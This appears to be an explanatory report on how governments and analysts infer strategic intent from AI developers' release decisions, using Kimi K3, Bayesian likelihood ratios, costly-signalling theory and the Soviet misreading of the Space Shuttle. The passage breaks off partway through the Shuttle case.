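# Inferring a Rival's Strategic Intent from Its AI Release Decisions

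## What are release decisions, and what does "intent" mean here?

A release decision is a developer's choice of whether, when, to whom, in what form and at what price to make an AI model or research result available. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China, make such choices many times a year. Governments, investors and commentators study them to learn what the models can do and to look for signs of strategic intent, meaning the goal an actor wants to reach against or relative to a rival. They have to infer that goal from the choices they can see.

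Commentators drew very different inferences about intent from Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled this language model on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Moonshot promised to publish them eleven days later for anyone to download. Quartz's *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street* presented K3 as part of a long Chinese bet on influence rather than profit. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave an explanation that doesn't depend on a national plan. He argued that Moonshot has too few chips to serve everyone, and that giving the model away lets it spread on other companies' hardware while Moonshot still sells subscriptions.

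### What an outsider can observe

Developers can do more than publish a model or keep it secret, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a December 2025 brief on Chinese models, treats release as a gradient. At one end are open-weight models, whose trained parameters (or "weights") anyone may download and run. With API access, people use a model through the developer's servers, and the weights stay private. Developers separately choose the price, the timing and whether to publish a technical paper, and they can combine these choices with any form of release.

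| Choice | What outsiders can see | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The model itself, its size and its behaviour under any test | Training data, total cost, any stronger model in reserve |
| API access | Answers, usage limits, terms of service | Weights, cost of serving users |
| Limited access | The developer's account, and that of a few chosen users | Behaviour in anyone else's hands |
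| Withholding | At most an announcement, or a gap in the product line | Abilities, reasons, often the model's existence |
| Price | The charge to the customer | Profit or loss on each sale, and who covers a loss |
| Timing | The date | When the model was ready, and who picked the date |
| Papers and technical reports | Methods and figures the authors chose to print | Failed attempts, data sources, costs outside the stated figure |

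Open weights expose the most, but less than the word "open" suggests. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American against confusing open weights with open source, a stricter standard that also gives outsiders the information and code they need to study how developers built the model. Licences also differ, and their terms are evidence of how a company hopes to earn money, which an observer who records only "open weights" will miss. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that the licence for Moonshot's earlier K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, to display the model's name, and that K3 came with new terms.

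Moonshot first offered K3 through an API and posted the weights on 27 July. Until then, nobody outside the company could inspect them, so early commentary on K3 as an open-weight model relied on Moonshot's promise to release them. Three days after the launch, Moonshot ran short of capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions. Users of a hosted model can see such a halt, but its cause can be much harder to establish. When DeepSeek froze new registrations in January 2025, many observers blamed a shortage of chips. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, attributes the freeze to poor planning for a sudden rush of users.

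When a developer limits access to a model, most people have to rely on the accounts of the few who have seen it. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic gave members of Congress a live demonstration of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Those members saw a demonstration that Anthropic had arranged. A missing model is even harder to interpret, because someone other than the developer may have made the decision. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models a month before Moonshot unveiled K3. A foreign analyst who knew only that the models were gone might have wrongly attributed their withdrawal to Anthropic's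 caution or to a technical fault.

A price list alone cannot show which company is attacking and which is defending. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes Chinese API prices as "designed to undercut American competitors". When OpenAI cut the price of one of its own models by 80% that summer, Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, explained the cut as a response to Chinese competition. Both interpretations may be right.

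Moonshot released K3 the day before Chinese President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which makes the date look significant. But Moonshot also had a booth at the conference, which gave it an obvious commercial reason to launch just beforehand. The motives for the Chinese releases around the Lunar New Year of 2026 are similarly unclear. Remler sees in them the "strategic ambition" of a national ecosystem, but in the same passage describes Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu using the holiday to compete for users.

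Readers can easily infer too much from the precise numbers in technical papers. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that its R1 model cost $294,000 to train on 512 Nvidia chips. That figure excludes the cost of the existing DeepSeek base model from which R1 was trained, so it is a poor guide to the cost of creating such a model from scratch.

### Capability, motive, intent and effect

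Capability is what a model or an actor can do, and testers can measure it without knowing the purpose behind it. One week after K3's launch, government institutes in Britain and the United States published a joint evaluation that placed the model's cyber skills well below those of other frontier models, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. Such findings go out of date quickly. By September, an American developer had judged a newer open-weight model from another Chinese company, Zhipu, comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits, according to a joint report published that November by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China (2026).

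A motive is a person's or organisation's reason for acting, such as money, reputation or fear of falling behind. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earned respect. Strategic intent is narrower because it is a goal concerning a rival. A founder can want engineers' respect without wanting anything to happen to OpenAI. A company that hopes to win OpenAI's customers does have a goal concerning a rival, but it is an ordinary commercial goal, very different from hoping to end American leadership in AI. A useful claim about intent therefore has to specify both the goal and the rival, so "Moonshot is competing" is too vague.

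An effect is whatever follows from an act, intended or not. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI. Investors had begun to doubt how many chips the industry would need if a good model could be so cheap. The loss hurt the leading American chip company, and so hurt the United States as China's rival. Yet DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia's chips, and nobody has produced evidence that the company or the Chinese government was aiming at Nvidia's shares. Kotasthane and his co-authors find no evidence that the party-state had any part in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They do think that R1's worldwide welcome persuaded the government that open models were politically valuable, and that it backed them more firmly afterwards. If so, the state's intent came after the effect, and its later enthusiasm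 is poor evidence of why DeepSeek published R1.

Writers easily shift between these categories. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote after K3 that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Ball was predicting a consequence, though the phrase sounds like an accusation, and the prediction would be equally sound or unsound if Moonshot wanted only customers. Remler's "designed to undercut" asserts an intent. A few sentences later, Remler makes a claim about effect, arguing that the spread of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Evidence of that leverage is not evidence of the design. Policy may not require evidence of intent, however, since a government worried that criminals will strip the safeguards from a downloadable model can act on the capability alone.

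### Whose intent?

Six kinds of actor may have a hand in a release, and they can want different things from it.

- **Researchers** may want other scientists to use and credit their work.
- **A founder** may have convictions, and may change them. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot said in March 2024 that giving away a leading model would probably be irrational, and a little over a year later his company was publishing its weights.
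- **The company** needs customers, staff and computing power.
- **Investors** want a return. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that the planned share listings of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on advanced AI remaining scarce and lucrative, which gives their backers a stake in closed models.
- **A ministry or regulator** may control permission. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires a security assessment before a public launch, and by early 2026 it had 820 language models on its register.
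- **The national leadership** sets priorities and can reward companies that follow them, or punish those that do not.

Saying "China intends" skips over this list. It implies that the national leadership had a goal, that the goal explains the release, and that the company either shared the goal or obeyed. Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. American official bodies use the shorthand freely. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) says China "has opted to go all in" on open-source AI, and the headline of the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) presents the choices of many companies as one national plot. The Stanford HAI brief instead describes a wide range of actors with diverse commercial strategies, and calls government support substantial but "not the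 sole determinant" of success. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has described how the company's AI team responded to a breakthrough by a Chinese rival, DeepSeek, by cancelling its holidays and sleeping at the office until it had a competitive model.

Remler replies that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the party, so "any company can function as an instrument of state power". That is a good reason for caution about Chinese software in sensitive places. It proves less about a particular release, because it shows that the state could give an order, not that it did. Permission to release a model is also weak evidence of an order, since the regulator has let hundreds of models through.

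Even when the sequence of events is public, it can be unclear who made a release decision. Alibaba had kept its most powerful models closed earlier in 2026, then announced shortly after Xi's speech that its next flagship would be open. Quartz attributes the reversal to the speech. But the announcement also came within days of K3's release, which had brought a domestic competitor worldwide attention, and Alibaba would have had reason to respond to that even without the speech.

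"OpenAI intends" has the same problem on a smaller scale. Ball's post was one employee's opinion, and a reader in Beijing who took it for company strategy would be guessing about its standing inside OpenAI. Chinese observers do make such leaps. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, treats a *New York Times* story about Chinese influence on AI and a Reuters report on a private security firm's test of K3 as parts of a deliberate American effort. It doesn't show that anyone directed both stories.

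### Hypothesis, base rate and diagnostic evidence

A hypothesis is a proposed explanation that is specific enough to be wrong. For K3, one hypothesis might be that Chinese leaders directed Moonshot to publish the weights to weaken American AI companies. Another might be that Moonshot's managers chose to publish them to gain users the company could not serve itself. "China is pursuing AI leadership" is too vague to be a hypothesis because almost any release would fit it. Hypotheses can be compatible, since managers with a commercial plan may also know that the release will please officials.

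A base rate is how often something is true in comparable cases, before anyone considers the new evidence. Here it would be the share of open-weight releases that followed a government's direction. Nobody has a reliable count, but American companies publish weights without prompting from Beijing. Meta did so with Llama in 2023, OpenAI and Google now offer open-weight families alongside their closed flagships, and the American start-up Thinking Machines released an open-weight model the day before K3 appeared. Someone who counts only Chinese releases, or only those after Xi's speech, may reasonably start from a higher base rate.

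Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. K3's open weights barely help distinguish the two hypotheses above, because both predict them. Moonshot's halt to new subscriptions fits the commercial hypothesis rather well, though a company under orders could run short of chips too. A dated instruction from a ministry would be far more diagnostic, since it would be unlikely to exist if the managers had decided alone. Vivid evidence is often not diagnostic. How far an observer should change their mind depends on the base rate as well as on the new evidence.

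### Who draws these inferences, and what depends on them

Intelligence services do this work for governments, mostly in secret, though the US National Security Agency and two other agencies issued a public advisory on Chinese AI companies in September 2026. Congressional committees combine such material with company documents and classified briefings. Think tanks publish their reasoning, so outsiders can check it. Investors' views show up in their trades. After K3's release, an index of semiconductor shares fell into a bear market, according to Quartz. Rival laboratories watch one another, and outsiders watch them too. One commentator in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) inferred that American labs were "clearly worried" from their chief executives' lobbying against open-weight models.

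Several government decisions depend partly on the answers. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) lists restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and rules for Chinese open models among the choices facing Washington. Officials have also considered putting Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Nathan Lambert's *Kimi K3*, published by Interconnects, cites reports of a possible order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they accepted liability for security breaches. The answers also matter to diplomats. Before Xi's planned visit to Washington in September, Osaji's *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026) urged the administration to go in with a clear awareness of China's "goals and intentions".

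The pace of development may be the largest decision. Lambert estimated that K3 had cut the gap between American and Chinese models, or between closed and open ones, from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. That estimate is about capability, but how a laboratory or government responds to it depends on what it thinks the other side wants. If leaders in Washington believe that Beijing is racing to overtake them, spending extra months on safety testing looks like helping an opponent. If they believe that Moonshot is trying to find customers, the same delay seems less risky, and an agreement to slow down is easier to imagine.

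Some of the people making these judgements also gain from them. Quartz reports that some venture capitalists who otherwise largely support the Trump administration see the security case against Chinese models as a pretext for protecting the pricing power of OpenAI and Anthropic. These investors have an interest too, since cheap open models help many of the start-ups they might fund. Lambert observes that developers have an incentive to exaggerate what their models can do, while their competitors have an incentive to exaggerate the dangers.

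## How much can a single release tell an observer about intent?

A single release usually shifts a careful observer's opinion by only a few percentage points. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the shift. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

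The base rate sets the odds before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however dramatic it looks.

### A worked example

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a strong model, and an analyst in a rival country asks whether it did so to weaken that country's AI firms. In this illustration, the analyst estimates from past cases that one such company in ten has this aim, which gives prior odds of 1 to 9. A company with the aim would very probably publish, since a free model draws customers away from firms that charge for theirs, and the analyst puts the chance at 90%. A company with an ordinary commercial motive might also publish, to win users or attract engineers, and the analyst puts that chance at 60%. The likelihood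 ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/6 and the probability from 10% to about 14%.

Suppose that ten out of 100 companies want to weaken a rival, and nine of those ten publish their weights. The other ninety have commercial motives, and 54 of them publish. Of the 63 companies that publish, nine are hostile. Hostile companies do usually publish, but a company that publishes is still six times as likely to have a commercial motive as a hostile one.

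An analyst's conclusion depends heavily on their prior. The same release would raise a prior of 2% to 3% and a prior of 30% to 39%. Both analysts can cite it as support, and the gap between their estimates has widened.

The result also depends on the estimate that 60% of commercial companies would publish. If only 20% would, the ratio would be 4.5 and the probability would reach 33%. An analyst can check the 60% estimate by looking at how often companies publish when nobody suspects them of serving a government. Mixed motives are harder to handle because this form of Bayes' rule needs two hypotheses that cover every case and don't overlap. The analyst therefore has to decide how strong a hostile aim must be to count, for instance strong enough to change what the company does.

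Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, argues that subjective probability judgements can be useful and that foreign policy officials harm high-stakes decisions by avoiding them. Some readers will object that made-up percentages give a guess false precision, but a colleague can dispute the 60% much more easily than the phrase "consistent with hostile intent".

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose five companies from the same country publish their weights within a few months, and the analyst asks whether all five releases are part of a common plan to weaken the rival. If the analyst treats the releases as independent evidence, the five likelihood ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 7.6, which raises the probability of a common plan from 10% to about 46%.

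That calculation is wrong if the companies were copying one another. Once the first had published and won attention, the others had a strong reason to follow, even without a plan. If they were certain to follow with or without one, each later release has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 14%. If a plan would have made following slightly more likely, with a ratio of 1.1 for each, the five releases together bring it to about 20%. Alibaba's engineers slept at the office in the rush to match DeepSeek, and that kind of reaction makes Chinese releases poor independent evidence.

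One strong observation can change the probability of a plan more than the whole series. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises it from 10% to 50%. A ministry's dated instruction to publish might have a ratio that high, even if analysts would seldom find one. If they would find such a document in 18% of cases with a plan, and mistake something else for one in 2% of cases without a plan, the ratio is still 9. Failing to find one would lower the probability only from 10% to about 8.5%.

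### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), and the distinction helps in finding strong evidence. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning rests on an understanding between the sender and the receiver, such as a diplomatic note or a company's blog post explaining that it publishes weights for the good of humanity. A deceiver can send a signal as easily as an honest person can, and Khrushchev did so deceptively when he boasted about Soviet missiles. An index is behaviour that observers believe reveals the truth because the actor cannot easily fake it.

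Published weights are a good index of capability, since anyone can run the model, but indices of intent are harder to find. An analyst might check whether a company that gives its model away is also hiring salespeople abroad, because a company hoping to earn money from the model needs them and one acting for a ministry may not. If half of commercial companies post such job advertisements and only 5% of the others do, seeing the advertisements would multiply the odds of the commercial explanation by ten.

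But if the analyst publishes this reasoning, or a rival government works it out, posting a few advertisements becomes a cheap way to look commercial. If 40% of the other companies start doing so, the ratio drops from 10 to 1.25, and an analyst who still uses the old figure is easier to fool than someone who never looked at the advertisements. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, raises the same problem for companies' displays of good conduct, asking how knowledge of a signal's role undermines the link between the signal and its content. Think tanks therefore face a difficult choice, because publishing an indicator lets outsiders check it but also lets the rival fake it. An index such as a large foreign sales force stays reliable longer, because faking one costs almost as much as employing one.

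Rosenstock points out that observers can treat anything a company visibly does as a signal, even if the company didn't intend one. K3's launch on the eve of Xi's speech may be an example.

### What makes a signal costly

Senders can make their signals harder to fake by making them costly. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for state leaders to do this. They can tie their hands with a commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs at the outset in something expensive, such as mobilising troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) distinguishes these methods by when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining the two distinctions gives four mechanisms, and Quek calls the additional two instalment costs and reducible costs.

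| Mechanism | When the sender pays | What the cost depends on | A release decision that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only by breaking its word | A developer publicly names the date on which it will post a model's weights |
| Sunk costs | Now | Nothing, since the money is gone either way | A developer keeps a finished model off the market for months of testing |
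| Instalment costs | Later | Nothing, since the payments fall due either way | A developer signs a binding contract to fund outside inspection for as long as the model is on sale |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender recovers some of the cost by following through | A developer builds data centres abroad before launching a paid service there |

Moonshot tied its hands a little by announcing when it would post K3's weights. Keeping the promise required nothing extra, and breaking it would have embarrassed the company in front of developers it was courting. The promise was therefore fair evidence that Moonshot meant to publish, but no evidence of why. The sunk-cost row covers decisions such as Anthropic's delay in releasing its first Claude model. In a 2023 brief, CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gave AI examples of all four mechanisms. Public commitments to test models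 tie a developer's hands, for example, and a developer may later recoup its investment in interpretable models. CSET also warned that companies may think about these costs differently from governments.

Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a costly act's value as evidence of intent depends on what it would cost a dishonest sender. An open release gives up some of the money a developer could have earned by selling access, but this isn't reliable evidence of goodwill. A company with too few chips to serve its customers gives up little, and a company that wants to hurt its rivals would accept losing sales in order to reduce theirs. If friendly, hostile and purely commercial developers would all accept the cost, the likelihood ratio stays close to 1, however large the sum.

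Quek tested the mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Each person saw one mechanism and one cost, then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
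|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three mechanisms, a small cost did not raise credibility but a large one did, though the evidence for instalments was weak. Reducible costs raised credibility at both levels, perhaps because readers could see that X would get its money back by following through. The experiment is better evidence of how people respond to signals than of whether they are right to respond that way. A threat with no cost should be equally credible under every mechanism, yet the scores in the first column range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of each description probably affected them.

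Real signals usually combine several mechanisms. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy blockaded Cuba and evacuated the families of American personnel from Guantanamo, which would reduce American losses if war came. Soviet military intelligence also reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Quek counts the evacuation and the hospital order as reducible costs, and notes that Khrushchev received the hospital report shortly before proposing a settlement. The order was also close to an index, because Khrushchev learned of it from intelligence officers rather than from a speech.

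### Can outsiders learn a great power's intentions at all?

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, thinks that evidence of this sort can never make a great power confident about another's intentions. "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers" (2014/15) makes the case, and International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015) summarises it. Rosato defines intentions as a state's plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. Only a handful of people know such plans, and they can lie about them, even in a democracy. Observers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, all of which Rosato considers inadequate.

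In Rosato's view, a state's domestic character is a poor guide to its intentions, because scholars with the archives open still argue about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or hegemony. Even a state that wants only security may try to get it by eliminating its rivals. Behaviour is no better a guide, since great powers rarely disarm enough to prove their intentions, and the delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not distinguish offensive from defensive weapons. Joining an international institution proves little when a powerful member can ignore its rules. Aggressive states also have reason to look peaceful, and sometimes the reverse is true. Even an observer who learned a state's present plans would not know its future ones, since leaders and circumstances change.

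Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) answered Rosato in *Correspondence*, an exchange in the same journal. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd had long worked on the opposing idea that states seeking only security can identify themselves by making sacrifices that a greedy state would avoid. The other two critics, Mark Haas and John Owen, had written on how shared or opposed ideologies shape what states expect of each other. Ideology is one of the kinds of evidence that Rosato dismisses. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model with players in a laboratory and reported strong support. These players risked far less than governments do, so the result helps show that the logic is sound but leaves open how often real states can use it.

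The dispute is partly about what counts as learning. Rosato concludes that great powers cannot be confident about each other's intentions, but an observer can learn a great deal without becoming confident. One who began 90% sure that a rival was hostile, then saw conduct nine times as likely from a friendly state as from a hostile one, would move to 50%. In the 2021 book *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato examines supposed cases of trust, such as Britain and the United States during their rapprochement, and argues that the parties still mistrusted each other, but continued mistrust doesn't show that their beliefs had stayed the same.

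A partial shift in belief can be enough to change policy. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They accept that full reassurance may not be achievable, but a rival that is unsure whether such AI is possible, or whether the United States would misuse it, may need only a little more reassurance to decide against a preventive war.

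Rosato's argument about the future is more convincing. A release is at most evidence of what a developer or a state wanted at the time, and a downloaded model remains in use long after those wishes have changed. His point about secrecy also applies to national leaders, whose discussions of AI strategy outsiders seldom see. It applies less well to companies, because founders give interviews, staff leave and talk, and licences show how a firm expects to be paid. An analyst can therefore hope to learn more about Moonshot's reasons than about the Chinese leadership's.

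Scholars disagree about how to infer intent even from a government's own statements. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan's "What Does China Want?" used Chinese statements to argue that Beijing's aims have stayed much the same. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) disputed its method and conclusion in *Correspondence*. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall objected that counting how often officials use a term such as "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to criticise it. One letter added that China's tolerance for risk has grown with its capabilities, even if its goals are unchanged.

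### Why reassurance is harder to read than a threat

Governments often want to know whether a release is harmless. This requires judging the credibility of a reassurance, and Yoder gives three reasons why that is harder than judging the credibility of a threat.

The first difficulty in inferring intent is that power shifts. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, even if its goals conflict with the stronger state's, because early opposition could cut short its rise. Friendly behaviour is then almost as likely from a hostile state as from a friendly one. Threats are more informative, since a state willing to fight while weak will probably be more willing once it is strong. Similarly, an AI developer that trails the leaders has reason to share its models and praise openness even if it would stop once ahead, so this conduct is weak evidence of how it would behave in the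 lead.

Reassurance is also hard to signal because it tends to weaken honest senders as well as dishonest ones. A state that cuts its army to calm one neighbour becomes more vulnerable to the others. A laboratory that holds back a model to calm a foreign government likewise falls behind its competitors. Honest senders may therefore offer only small gestures, which dishonest ones can copy. By contrast, a state that means its threat usually gains something from backing it up, because the weapons it buys will be useful if war comes.

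Reassurance is also harder when the observer doesn't know which issue lies behind an act. China's push for control of the South China Sea might be about natural resources, regional military power, shipping or national identity, and Washington cares much more about some of these than others. Yoder compares the problem to an equation with two unknowns, because the observer can't work out the sender's goals on one issue without knowing how much the sender cares about the others. A hostile state will point to whichever motive sounds least alarming, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its expansion as a wish to reunite Germans. A state making a threat, by contrast, wants its rival to know exactly what it will fight for.

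A Chinese model that takes customers from American companies could reveal little about Beijing's wider aims, even though the conflict over sales is real. In the late nineteenth century, the United States similarly quarrelled with Britain over matters in the Western Hemisphere, although the two turned out to agree on most of the larger questions that Britain cared about.

Patell and Guest also describe a "type shift problem": models of signalling usually assume that a sender's character is fixed, but officials come and go, and people who gain great power may begin to want more. They also doubt that tying hands would work when the prize is very large, since a government planning to break its promise would accept the punishment in order to win. Observers may also disagree about who is sending the signal. Patell and Guest quote research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities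 of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Such observers might then mistake a company's promise for one made by Washington.

Even a concession meant to reassure, and made at some sacrifice, can widen disagreement among observers. *Price of Peace*, which used two survey experiments to study American opinion on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, found that the people who distrusted Iran least were the most ready to change their minds. Sceptics began with more doubt and also gave the same concession less weight as evidence.

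Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance. One remedy is for the observer to change its own behaviour. If a declining state imposes some limited containment whatever the rising state does, a hostile rising state gains less by pretending to be friendly, so friendly acts become better evidence of its intent. In AI, a government that kept the same moderate restrictions on foreign models whatever their makers declared would give those makers less reason to offer insincere reassurances.

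### The limit on inferring goals from behaviour

So far the analyst has assumed that a company wanting to hurt its rivals would probably do things that hurt them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that nobody can infer an actor's goals from its behavior without some assumption about how it pursues them. Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, a field that tries to build machines that infer what people want by watching what they do.

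In their set-up, a policy, π, describes what an actor does in every situation. A reward function, R, scores each possible action in each situation, and so represents the actor's goals. A planner, p, turns goals into behaviour, and contains all the actor's skill, bias and error. A planner and a reward function explain the behaviour if p(R) = π. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this condition. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever goals it is given.

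A release shows the difficulty:

- A company wants to weaken its rivals, always picks the act that serves its goal best, and publishes the weights.
- A company wants to strengthen its rivals, always picks the act that serves its goal worst, and publishes the weights.

Watching more releases would not help, because these companies would behave identically in every other situation as well. The theorem holds even when the observer knows the policy perfectly. A leaked memo would not settle the question by logic alone either, because the second company would write the same memo. An analyst who trusts the memo is assuming, quite reasonably, that people don't systematically tell their colleagues the opposite of what they want.

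Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simpler explanation does not rule out the second company, absurd as it seems. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Turning the first company into the second means reversing its goal and its planner, which adds very little to the program. Some empty explanations are simpler still, such as that the actor wants nothing and just behaves as it does, or that it wants to do exactly what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, given a reasonable programming language, such explanations are about as short as any can be. They argue informally that the sensible explanation is longer, because a true account of human bias would need so much detail.

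Few people would worry that a company always does the opposite of what it wants, but the theorem shows that the assumptions that rule this out come from somewhere other than the company's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think people must already share many of them because they so often agree about what others want. An analyst who adds some of these assumptions can infer intent again.

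The most common model of how goals lead to choices is noisy rationality, which assumes that actors usually choose what serves their goals and make large mistakes less often than small ones. In its standard form, the probability of choosing an act is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the act's value to the actor and β measures how reliably the actor picks the better option. Suppose a hostile company, one that wants to weaken its rivals, values publishing a model's weights two units more than keeping them private, and a commercial company values publishing one unit less. If β is 1, the hostile company publishes 88% of the time and the commercial one 27%. Publication is then 3.3 times as likely from the hostile company, which raises a 10% prior probability of hostility to 27%. If β is 3, the figures are nearly 100% and 5%, the ratio is 21, and the same prior rises to 70%. The release and the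 assumed goals are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the analyst's estimate of β, the company's competence.

An analyst who overrates a rival's competence will interpret its mistakes as deliberate. Observers who took DeepSeek's registration freeze as a sign of a chip shortage may have overrated its planning in this way. Assuming that all errors are random can also mislead, because people and organisations make systematic errors too, such as caring too much about the next few months. Some researchers include specific biases like this one in their model of the decision-maker and infer its goals and biases together.

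An analyst can also learn how an actor plans from cases where its goal is clear, and apply this where the goal is in doubt. A company raising money or competing for engineers has fairly obvious aims, and the analyst can see how well it pursues them before deciding how much design to read into its releases. It also helps to consider only goals that the actor's owners and officials could plausibly hold, and to assume that those goals stay stable over the period. None of these assumptions is safe, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite work showing that a wrong model of someone's goals can lead to confident but disastrous decisions. People also differ over what sensible behaviour looks like. In a 1984 study they cite, the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and analysts in Washington and Beijing may likewise disagree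 about what an ordinary company would do with a good model.

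## When have technology rivals misread each other's purposes?

In the 1970s, Soviet engineers looked for a hidden purpose behind the United States' reusable spacecraft because the American plans didn't match what they thought a sensible country would do. American intelligence agencies made a similar mistake about the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, as did American computer scientists about Japan in the 1980s. Historians can now use archives, declassified estimates and memoirs to find where each inference went wrong.

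### The Space Shuttle as a weapon

When President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle in 1972, NASA justified it as a cheaper way to reach orbit. Most of the vehicle would be reusable, and NASA planned as many as 60 flights a year. Soviet institutes checked the economics. Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran TsNIIMash, the leading Soviet space research institute, described their reasoning in a 1995 interview quoted in The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*. He recalled that the Americans had been putting less than 150 tons a year into orbit and now proposed to launch 1,770 tons and bring 820 tons back. NASA promised to cut costs tenfold, but TsNIIMash calculated that the Shuttle would save nothing. Mozzhorin concluded that the programme "clearly had a focused military goal".

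The Soviet calculation was sound. The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year, and each flight cost far more than NASA had promised. But the Soviet analysts misjudged why NASA had made a false promise. They assumed that the Americans could do the same sums, so they concluded that the promise was a cover story. The Space Review concludes instead that the Americans "were lying to themselves". NASA had to win over a White House that wanted savings, and the Shuttle would save money only if it flew very often, so NASA's planners assumed that it would.

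A secret weapons programme might well advertise savings that did not exist, but so might a civilian programme fighting for its budget. NASA's claim of savings therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Analysts in Moscow saw it as strong evidence because they considered only whether NASA was deceitful or honest and competent, and overlooked the possibility that it was over-optimistic.

Two mathematicians at the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, developed the military theory in most detail. Okhotsimsky had directed the trajectory modelling for the first Soviet intercontinental missile and for Sputnik. Their 1976 report was known only by rumour for decades, until the Russian researcher Pavel Shubin found it in the archives, as Day recounts in *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle*.

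The Space Review's *Target Moscow* follows their argument step by step. They first cited the 1974 *Aeronautics and Space Report*, an annual report from the American president to Congress, as describing the Defense Department as the Shuttle's main potential user. This was a mistranslation, as the English text called it an important future user. They added that two joint NASA-Pentagon committees oversaw the programme, and treated the Shuttle's military purpose as settled.

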